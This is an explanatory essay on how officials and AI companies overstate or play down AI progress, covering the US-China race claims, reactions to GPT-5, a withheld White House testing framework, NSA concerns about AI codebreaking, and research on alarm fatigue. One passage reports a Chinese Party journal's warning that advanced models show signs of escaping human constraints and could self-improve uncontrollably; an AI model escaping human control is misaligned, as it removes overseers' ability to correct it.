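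Trump repeated his opposition to AI regulation at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. He called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he then said his government opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a web page promoting an interview he gave there, lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's priorities.

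The next day Trump sounded less opposed to limits. He said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). He has also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has published much detail.

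Unlike politicians who warned of a missile gap, Trump says that America is far ahead. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains how this claim can still serve as an argument against slowing down. If the government treats being first as essential to national security, it can treat anything that slows American companies as a danger to the country. But a large lead is also a strong reason to think that a country can be cautious and stay ahead. If China is a year behind, a three-month delay for safety tests would leave America nine months ahead. Trump's argument works only if America could easily lose its lead, which contradicts his claim that it is far ahead.

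### Companies as suppliers of the claim

Officials often get their view of the race from the companies that would benefit from it. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Such claims became especially common after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as good as OpenAI's best public one. Companies and officials drew very different conclusions from China's progress.

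| Speaker | Date | Claim | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | DeepSeek had nearly matched American models that were seven to ten months older | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | America's lead is "not wide and is narrowing" | Freedom to train on copyrighted work, and relief from state AI laws |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | June 2025 | China is perhaps three to six months behind | Fewer limits on selling American chips abroad |
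| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2025 | China "is going to win", then "nanoseconds behind" | Lighter regulation and more customers for American chips |

Amodei and Huang each recommended the policy that suited his company. Amodei's company buys chips and competes with Chinese labs, while Huang's sells chips and wants Chinese customers. Their disagreement is useful to officials because it shows that a small gap doesn't by itself favour either tighter or looser controls. The underlying dispute is over whether China would fall behind or learn to make its own chips if it were cut off from American ones.

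European officials have relied more directly on the companies' claims. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that when the current budget was negotiated, people had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. When a researcher asked for the evidence, the Commission relied partly on public statements by Amodei, Huang and Sam Altman. Dozens of scientists then signed a letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, which they regarded as the companies' marketing.

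Her forecast has held up better than the evidence for it justified. "Approach human reasoning" is vague, but an AI that could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 arguably fits the description. The problem was that companies raising money supplied the date, and a public official repeated it with the Commission's authority to an audience deciding how to spend public money. Someone who heard the same date from both an executive and the Commission might have thought that the two had reached it independently.

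European leaders more often say that they are behind and ask for money to catch up. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, reported to the Commission that Europe was losing ground in advanced technology and needed €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year, for AI among many other things. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. She rejected the idea that Europe had come too late, and said that global leadership was "still up for grabs". A government asking for money has the strongest case when the gap is alarming but can still be closed. Europe does lag behind the United States. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 40 notable models from American developers in 2024 and three from European ones.

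### How far behind China is

Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". But AI is easier to assess than Soviet missiles were in one respect. Anyone can test a model once a Chinese company releases it, whereas American analysts in 1959 could only guess what was in Khrushchev's factories.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined scores from many benchmarks into a single scale and measured how long Chinese developers took to match each advance by the best American models. It reported in early 2026 that the lag since 2023 had averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in December. On this measure, "nanoseconds" was wrong, Sacks's estimate was at the short end of the range, and Amodei's was about right for the whole period.

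Whether seven months is "a lot" depends on how fast AI improves. If AI's hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated, a model seven months ahead is nearly three times as capable by that measure. An official could truthfully call the same lag tiny in calendar time or large in ability. Trump may also have meant something else, such as chips. America has far more of the world's AI computing power than China, and that advantage could matter more in future than it does in today's test scores.

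The measured lag could also understate or overstate the real gap. It covers only released models, and the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was well ahead of anything the company sold at the time, so the gap between the best unreleased models may be longer. Chinese developers may also tune their models to do well on familiar benchmarks, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. But they may be holding back stronger models too.

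A short lag also doesn't show that China is about to take the lead. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models, a shortcut that helps a lab keep up with its rivals but is much less useful for overtaking them. If Chinese labs rely heavily on it, they could remain seven months behind for years, and would slow down if the American labs did.

### Is there a race?

Some critics think that talk of a race is dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, argued that this language could do harm even without a real race, by making countries less willing to talk and share precautions. They also argued that if the language started a real race, developers might neglect safety and the competition could lead to conflict. They suggested that governments describe AI as a common project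 instead.

Seven years later Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. By then American politicians and executives were talking about a race to AGI that would give the winner lasting dominance. He found little evidence that China's government was racing to build AGI. It seemed more interested in spreading existing AI through industry and public services. He feared that if Americans kept insisting there was a race, China might conclude that it had to join.

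Rendall and colleagues agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They think an American attempt to get there first would carry three dangers. America might lose. A state that feared permanent defeat might start a war before its rival's AI was ready. Or hurried developers might build something that nobody could control, in which case neither country would win. They want the United States to work on safety, both on its own and with China, and to avoid provoking a race. Evidence about China's intentions is limited, however, because outsiders can see official statements and released products but not secret programmes. China's government could also decide to race later.

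Defenders of competition reply that the rivalry is real. Both countries' armed forces use AI, and an advantage in hacking or weapons could matter long before AGI. Some Chinese companies are also more ambitious than critics suggest when they describe China as focused on practical uses of AI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

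Governments can argue for spending without claiming that China is about to win. In *Import AI 473*, Clark summarises a paper by RAND, a research organisation that often works for the American government, on how the United States can keep a "geopolitical advantage" on the way to superintelligence. The paper recommends spending money now to keep several options open, because nobody knows how the next phase will go. This reasoning supports some spending even if America has a comfortable lead, but it doesn't establish how much. Clark is also a co-founder of Anthropic, which could receive some of the money.

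Defenders and critics of competition can both cite the missile gap. There was no gap in 1961, but the Soviet Union was a real rival with a working missile, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. Defenders can say the alarm was early, not foolish. Critics can answer that the Soviet Union built so many partly because the United States had just built 1,000 Minutemen against a force that hardly existed. Historians still disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a response. In 1972 the two countries signed their first agreement to limit such missiles, and each could check the other's numbers with its own satellites.

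## Why governments play down or conceal AI progress

Officials who exaggerate a foreign rival's progress in AI may also play down or conceal progress at home to calm voters, protect an industry or stop a rival from learning what their country can do. Each motive leads them to leave out different things, so what they omit can help show which motive they have.

### Calming voters, protecting an industry, hiding a capability

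A minister who tells voters that AI will soon do most office work will have to say what the government plans to do about it. Calling such forecasts overblown is easier, and it also weakens demands for new laws. But a reassuring official may be right. On 9 October 1957, five days after the launch of Sputnik, President Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Secret U-2 photographs had already disproved an earlier fear that the Soviets led in bombers. Eisenhower couldn't say so, and many Americans took his calm for complacency.

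A government protecting its AI industry wants AI to seem useful enough to buy but too limited to need regulating, so its officials will praise AI's effect on productivity and dismiss AGI in the same speech. The same motive can affect trade policy, because selling AI chips to a rival country is easier to defend if the chips seem unlikely to give that country a decisive advantage.

Officials hiding a capability from a rival can still boast about their country's AI in general, which may even deter the rival. They will avoid mentioning the particular system or how it works.

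### When states conceal and when they reveal

Some military capabilities work only while they are secret. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) explain that if a state reveals such a capability, its rival may find a way to counter it, but a rival that doesn't know how strong the state is has no reason to back down. Most earlier scholars thought that states had little incentive to reveal these capabilities. Green and Long argue that in a long peacetime competition a state sometimes has an incentive to reveal one, and is more likely to do so if it could replace the capability with something similar and if the rival might be unable to counter it.

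Suppose a secret way into a rival's military networks would be worth $10 billion to a state in a war, and the chance of war is 20 per cent. The secret's expected value is then $2 billion. If the state reveals it, there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival will block it, so the expected loss is $1.6 billion. If deterring the rival is worth only $500 million, the state should stay silent. But if another method could replace three quarters of what the state would lose, the expected loss falls to $400 million, and the state should reveal the secret. The expected loss is also $400 million if there is no substitute but the rival has only a 20 per cent chance of blocking the way in, so the state should reveal the secret in that case too.

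A state can also reveal what it can do while hiding how it does it. In the 1980s the United States Navy said openly that in a war it would hunt the Soviet Union's missile submarines, which the Soviet government had counted on being able to hide. The navy kept secret the details of how it tracked them.

A state may go on concealing its strength even when war is close and a threat might prevent it. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, points out that a strong state in a crisis wants to look strong to get a better settlement, but would want to look weak if fighting began. Suppose a concession from the opponent is worth 10 to the strong state, a war that takes the opponent by surprise is worth 6, and a war against a prepared opponent is worth 2. The state does better by showing its strength only if it thinks the opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to back down.

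Slantchev's motivating case is China's entry into the Korean War. In October 1950 China warned through India's ambassador that it would intervene if American troops advanced into North Korea, but it hid the troops that would have made the warning believable. Slantchev (2008), in slides on the same problem, quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who was puzzled that China chose a surprise attack with "no prospect of deterrence". If strong states sometimes feign weakness, a country's silence about its AI progress is poor evidence that it has made none.

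The theory fits some kinds of AI progress better than others. A list of flaws in a rival's software loses its value as soon as the rival repairs them, so a state will keep the list secret. An AI that finds new flaws every week is harder to counter, and a state might gain by letting a rival know that it has one. A rival can't counter a better way to train models, but can copy it. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), part of an exchange with Green and Long, discusses this risk that technology will spread. The risk may well be the main reason for secrecy about AI.

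A state may also reveal just enough about a capability to mislead a competitor. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that this can provoke the competitor into spending money on defences against something it only partly understands. A vague hint that an AI can shut down power grids might do this at almost no cost.

Unlike military submarines, the best AI models belong to companies, which want to impress investors and publish mathematical proofs. An American official who wants to keep an AI capability secret therefore usually has to persuade a company to stay quiet.

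### The disappointment of GPT-5

The best-documented case of American officials playing down AGI began with the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5. Many people expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4, released in March 2023, as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sam Altman encouraged them. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (Goldman 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). The night before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*.

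OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the launch went badly. Some charts in the presentation had bars that didn't match their numbers. The system that chose between a fast model and a slower, better one for each question broke down on the first day, so many people got worse answers than they should have. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users were fond of, then brought it back for paying customers after users protested.

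Two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which one model would improve itself, leave the others far behind and become a godlike superintelligence. He argued that instead the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming specialised (Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025)). Sacks also called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself" (Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*). He described the situation as "Goldilocks", with five American companies competing hard, but said "this could change" (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)).

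Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, went further that month, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

The evidence could not support that. Sacks's observations showed that no company had begun a rapid take-off by August 2025, but few people had predicted one by then. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published that April by a group that included a former OpenAI researcher, placed the take-off in 2027. GPT-5 was also a poor guide to what the labs could do. OpenAI built it to be cheap enough for hundreds of millions of people to use, and in July an unreleased OpenAI model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. OpenAI had also released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the last step look small.

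A disappointing launch was still some evidence that AGI was further off. Suppose that in July 2025 an official put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 20 per cent. Suppose too that the official thought a disappointing GPT-5 was 50 per cent likely if AGI was that close, and 90 per cent likely if it wasn't. After the launch, the official's estimate should have fallen to

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.12.

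A fall from 20 to 12 per cent is a substantial revision, but a government that thought it should prepare for a 20 per cent chance would have most of the same reasons to prepare for a 12 per cent chance.

Transformer warned at the time that policymakers would conclude that AI was slowing down and lose interest in preparing for transformative AI, although tests showed progress was still fast. METR estimated that GPT-5 could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take people a little over two hours. Eight months later, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. By December 2026, AI had helped solve two of the Millennium Prize problems.

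Part of Sacks's argument has held up better than Krishnan's. No company has pulled far ahead of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept overtaking each other, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. AI has also spread through the economy more slowly than many executives forecast. But the models' similar scores showed only that the companies were improving at similar speeds, which could still have been fast.

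Neither adviser seems to have publicly withdrawn what he wrote. In November 2025, Sacks blamed Americans' dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). In January 2026, he warned that pessimism could lose America the AI race (Fortune, 2026). Krishnan's departure from the White House became public in June (South China Morning Post, 2026, *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position*). In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Sacks told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

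Sacks had obvious reasons to play AGI down. He opposed heavy regulation and wanted American companies to sell more chips abroad. In the week of his post, the administration was completing a deal that let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The deal would have been harder to defend if the chips might help China build AGI. Two months earlier, his estimate that China was not far behind had also helped the case for selling chips. His statements are consistent with a wish to protect the industry, but they don't prove that he said more than he believed. He published his reasons, and many investors and engineers drew similar conclusions from the same launch.

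The administration's language has since changed far more than Sacks's. In October 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Superintelligence means AI well beyond AGI, which Trump's adviser Sacks had called overhyped fourteen months earlier. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the force and said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

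### The unpublished testing framework

The White House is more secretive about how it tests AI models than about whether they are powerful. In August, officials said they had finished the voluntary testing framework Trump ordered in June, but they would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

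Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the identity of the "trusted partners" it mentions, the legal authority behind it, and the terms on which companies could join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

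On 30 October the government said it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and could not release any part of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

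The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three legal exemptions, for classified information, information protected by another law, and internal deliberations or legal advice. There are good reasons to classify some of it. If the government published its test of hacking ability, a developer could train a model to pass it, and a foreign government would learn which abilities worried American officials most. These reasons don't obviously justify withholding who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can object. A judge in such a case can read the withheld pages in private, so someone outside the administration may eventually be able to judge whether the secrecy is excessive.

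VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. If that is right, officials have seen models that they thought too dangerous to release, and voters don't know how many there were or what they could do. VandeHei found it unclear why the administration keeps this quiet. One possible reason is that Trump has promised not to regulate AI, and publishing a list of blocked models would show that his government does. The list would also alarm people.

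### The request to stop breaking codes

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. VandeHei reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They had been discussing this privately with the government since the summer.

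On 3 December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had made the request weeks earlier, before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. VandeHei adds that it is unclear whether every company complied, and that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. On 8 December, the NSA disputed such accounts and said it wasn't slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

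By then the government had already confused people with two statements on 2 December. The NSA called the encryption flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint notice from the NSA and two other federal bodies said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true, because a spy can copy encrypted files now and read them years later, once somebody has broken the code. But the NSA wanted organisations to hurry, the joint notice was meant to keep the public calm, and both audiences saw both statements. Bitcoin fell sharply and the shares of cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

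Officials and companies then coordinated what they said. OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on 5 December, and the White House circulated it with a statement from Clayton. An American official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) that "the world is not ending", the phrase they used as their title. In the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They also said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

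The companies neither confirmed nor denied that the NSA had asked for a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which is an argument against a pause. They left out the claim, reported by VandeHei, that they might be able to break encryption with enough computing power. A reader who learned only that there was no immediate threat would probably think AI was further from breaking encryption than the companies privately believed.

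There is a strong case for leaving it out. Learning that an approach works can encourage a rival to try it, and codebreaking is close to a pure case for concealment in Green and Long's theory, because anyone who knows that a code is weak can switch to another. The public also loses little by not knowing which code is affected, since the remedy for all of them is to move to the new standards. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are bringing their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is expensive, and it gives other organisations better evidence of the urgency than the wording of the official notices does.

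The NSA has kept a discovery like this secret before. When IBM designed a widely used American cipher in the 1970s, its researchers knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and strengthened the cipher against it. They agreed with the NSA not to explain why, because that would have revealed the attack. Academic researchers did not publish it until around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM described these events in 1994.

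A secret of this kind is unlikely to last as long now. OpenAI and Anthropic found their weaknesses separately within months of each other, and a Chinese company with similar models could do the same. Secrecy may therefore give defenders a valuable year or two to replace old encryption, but it can't protect that encryption permanently. If the NSA had wanted only to exploit the weaknesses, it would have said nothing. Its warning will lead foreign governments to change their codes too, so the agency gave up some ability to spy to protect American systems.

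### What Beijing believes

Chinese officials have mostly described AI as a tool for industry and public services. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI development should be oriented towards applications. That August the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to raise the use of AI agents and smart devices above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These are adoption targets, which a country can meet without building AGI.

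In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide. It warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

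Outside observers can explain this combination in several ways.

| What Beijing may believe or want | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI matters mainly as a tool for industry | Years of official plans and targets | The *Qiushi* essay treats runaway AI as a real possibility |
| AGI is the goal, and officials are hiding this | China is behind, so it gains if America doesn't hurry; in 2025 officials reportedly advised AI researchers not to travel to the United States | Several leading Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and a large secret project would need scarce chips |
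| AI is becoming dangerous, and officials are increasingly worried | The essay; Xi had also called for early-warning and emergency systems in April 2025 | One essay in a Party journal isn't a policy |
| Warnings can help to slow America down | Shared limits would cost the country in front more | Limits would bind Chinese companies too, and *Qiushi* is mainly for Party readers |

Translation makes the problem worse. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. Analysts who disagree about whether China is racing to AGI can each cite the translation that supports their view.

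The view that China is concealing a race is the hardest to test, because its supporters can treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the concealment is working. Slantchev's model shows that a strong state might feign weakness, not that any particular quiet state is strong. The travel restrictions are weak evidence too, since a government would also want to protect ordinary trade secrets.

The most likely explanation is that officials disagree or have been changing their minds. An industry ministry can want AI in every factory while security officials worry about losing control of it. A worried government that is behind in AI also has a selfish reason to propose limits. The essay appeared in the month Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", so it may have prepared Party members for an agreement the leadership already wanted.

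China's use of its scarce chips would be better evidence of whether it is racing to AGI than its journals are. A government racing to AGI would concentrate its chips in one or two enormous training projects, while one mainly interested in applications would spread them among many companies and cities. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or running existing ones for customers.

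## What repeated false alarms do to listeners

People who follow AI have heard executives announce AGI several times, and have heard a White House adviser say that the idea of imminent AGI had been proved wrong. After enough failed claims, listeners may stop paying attention to new ones, including true ones. This is alarm fatigue, a weaker response to warnings after earlier ones proved false or premature. Executives may not mean an AGI announcement as a warning, but listeners deciding whether to prepare will treat it much like one.

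### False, early and averted

Some alarms are false. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles after its satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Other alarms are premature, because the event they warn of happens later than expected. OpenAI raised one in 2019, when it withheld GPT-2 for fear of a kind of misuse that came years later.

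Other warnings look false because people acted on them. In the 1990s, engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little broke. People still disagree about how much of the work was necessary, because countries such as Italy did far less and also had few problems.

A listener who counts late predictions and averted disasters as failures will misjudge the people who gave the warnings. If each of a forecaster's predictions has come true two years late, it makes sense to add two years to the next one rather than ignore it. Counting an averted disaster as a failure is worse, because it penalises forecasters for the warnings that did the most good. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview led software companies to repair thousands of flaws. If no wave of break-ins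 follows, outsiders will struggle to tell whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger or reduced it.

### What five failures show

Suppose a listener has no idea how reliable a company's announcements are. Let r be the company's reliability, meaning the share of its declarations that turn out to be true. The listener starts out thinking every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior, so the expected reliability is one half. The company then declares AGI five times and is wrong each time. A company with reliability r would be wrong five times in a row with probability (1 − r)⁵, so the listener should now give much less weight to high values of r. The expected reliability becomes

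∫ r(1 − r)⁵ dr / ∫ (1 − r)⁵ dr = (1/42) / (1/6) = 1/7,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After n failures and no successes, the answer is 1/(n + 2). The company loses most of its credibility early: its first failure lowers the figure from one half to one third, while its fifth lowers it only from one sixth to one seventh. How the listener scores each case also matters a great deal. If two of the five warnings were about disasters that precautions averted, and the listener counts them as correct, expected reliability is 3/7.

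It is tempting to conclude from the five failures that AGI itself is unlikely. One in seven is the chance that the sixth declaration is true only if the listener knows nothing except the company's record. Most listeners also have other evidence, such as test results. They need to ask whether the company is more likely to declare AGI when it has arrived than when it hasn't. Suppose the other evidence puts the chance that AGI has arrived at 20 per cent, and that the company would announce it with a probability of 90 per cent either way. After the announcement, the chance is

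0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2.

When a company with a record of false alarms announces that it has built AGI, listeners have little or no reason to change their estimate of whether it has. An unreliable source's claim does little to establish that something happened, but it isn't evidence against it either. The announcement would lower the estimate only if the company were less likely to announce AGI when it had it than when it didn't, which would be odd.

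Listeners can learn a little about AGI from the failures, because on five occasions it had not arrived. What they should conclude depends on what they believed before. Someone certain that AGI would arrive within 20 years, with each year equally likely, would have given the first year a 1 in 20 chance. If five years pass without AGI, the chance for the sixth year is 1 in 15, so this listener should think arrival in the coming year is more likely than it was at the start. Someone who suspected that AGI was impossible should instead become a little more confident of that.

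### Acting on a doubtful warning

A listener doesn't have to believe a warning to have good reason to act on it. Let p be the probability that the event will happen. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, which is what people waste by preparing for an event that never comes, and let M be the cost of a miss, which is the extra harm they suffer if it comes and they haven't prepared. Preparing has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. It is better to prepare when

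p > C / (C + M).

A long record of false alarms doesn't show that people were foolish to respond. Suppose a government would waste $5 billion by preparing for mass unemployment that never came, and would lose $95 billion if mass unemployment came and it was unprepared. It should prepare if the probability is above 5 per cent. If it faced many separate warnings with these stakes, each with a 6 per cent chance of being true, it would be right to act on all of them, although about 94 in every 100 would be false. By the same reasoning, a probability of one in seven is enough whenever being unprepared would cost more than six times as much as a false alarm.

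A well-known weakness of the rule is that if M is the extinction of humanity, the threshold is so close to zero that anyone's warning seems enough to justify acting. But acting on one warning uses money and attention that could have gone to another, and a precaution can create dangers too. Supporters of fast AI development argue that a pause would be dangerous because it would help China. So someone deciding what to do about a very unlikely catastrophe has to compare several possible actions, not just one precaution with doing nothing.

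The rule also treats each alarm separately. For someone who issues warnings, C should include the harm done if people ignore the next one. Researchers who study other hazards have tried to measure that harm.

### Evidence from other hazards

Psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf* made the problem well known. In his experiments, volunteers expected a painful electric shock, learned that it was cancelled, and then faced the same threat again. The second threat frightened them less. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a UCL Warning Research Centre briefing note that cites the book, adds that people become less likely over time to take precautions against a hazard when many of the warnings about it are false. However, Breznitz measured fear, and people who are less afraid can still take precautions.

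Deaths are a more direct measure. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used data on United States tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed), adjusting for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they struck. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more. This is worrying, but the study was not an experiment, and areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways that the calculation missed.

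*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which 354 participants decided, over a series of simulated nights, whether to spend money on salting a town's roads. Each participant saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. People who had received more false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, and a slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) recommended that authorities give the public such probabilities.

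People may notice how often alarms are false and still respond badly. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. This is a poor strategy if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. When 75 per cent of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75 per cent of the time, but someone who responds to a random 75 per cent of them is right only 62.5 per cent of the time.

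Other researchers have found little or no fatigue. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas about Bertha and Fran, two hurricanes that struck less than two months apart in 1996. Officials had told people in South Carolina to leave before each storm, but both came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (1998) reports that the false alarm over Bertha had little influence on whether people left for Fran. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where about three quarters of tornado warnings are false. The false-alarm ratio in people's counties did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

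These results conflict partly because people in the laboratory learned at once whether each alarm was true. Residents in the tornado surveys got much less feedback and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and people can't tire of false alarms they haven't noticed. The kind of false alarm matters too. South Carolinians could see on television what Fran had done to North Carolina, so they had reason to think officials had warned them of a real danger. Responding to a tornado warning may also take only a few minutes in a cellar, which is worth doing even if three warnings in four are false.

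If residents don't know their county's false-alarm ratio, it is unclear how a high ratio could lead to more tornado deaths. They may have learned from experience that false alarms are common without knowing the ratio, or a high ratio may be a sign of some other local problem. The surveys also relied on what people said about their own behaviour, while Simmons and Sutter counted casualties.

Only some of this applies to AGI. Tornadoes regularly follow warnings, which helps keep the warnings credible. AGI can arrive only once, so every announcement before then is false, and no earlier success can restore people's trust. This could make fatigue worse than it is with storms. A company's record is also less informative, because five false announcements could come from a careless company or from one that will be right the sixth time. Listeners can learn more from claims that a company makes often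 and that can soon be checked, such as predictions of what its next model will be able to do.

In the storm studies, the same public authorities gave most of the warnings, so people could reasonably trust the next warning less after a false alarm. But claims about AI come from competing companies, academics, officials and people who have resigned. If Jensen Huang announced AGI too early, that is no reason to doubt an Anthropic researcher who warns that nobody knows how to control it.

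### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI made a false claim about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, runs a website that records which of these problems are still open. Within a year of the claim, AI produced mathematical results far more important than the ones OpenAI had claimed.

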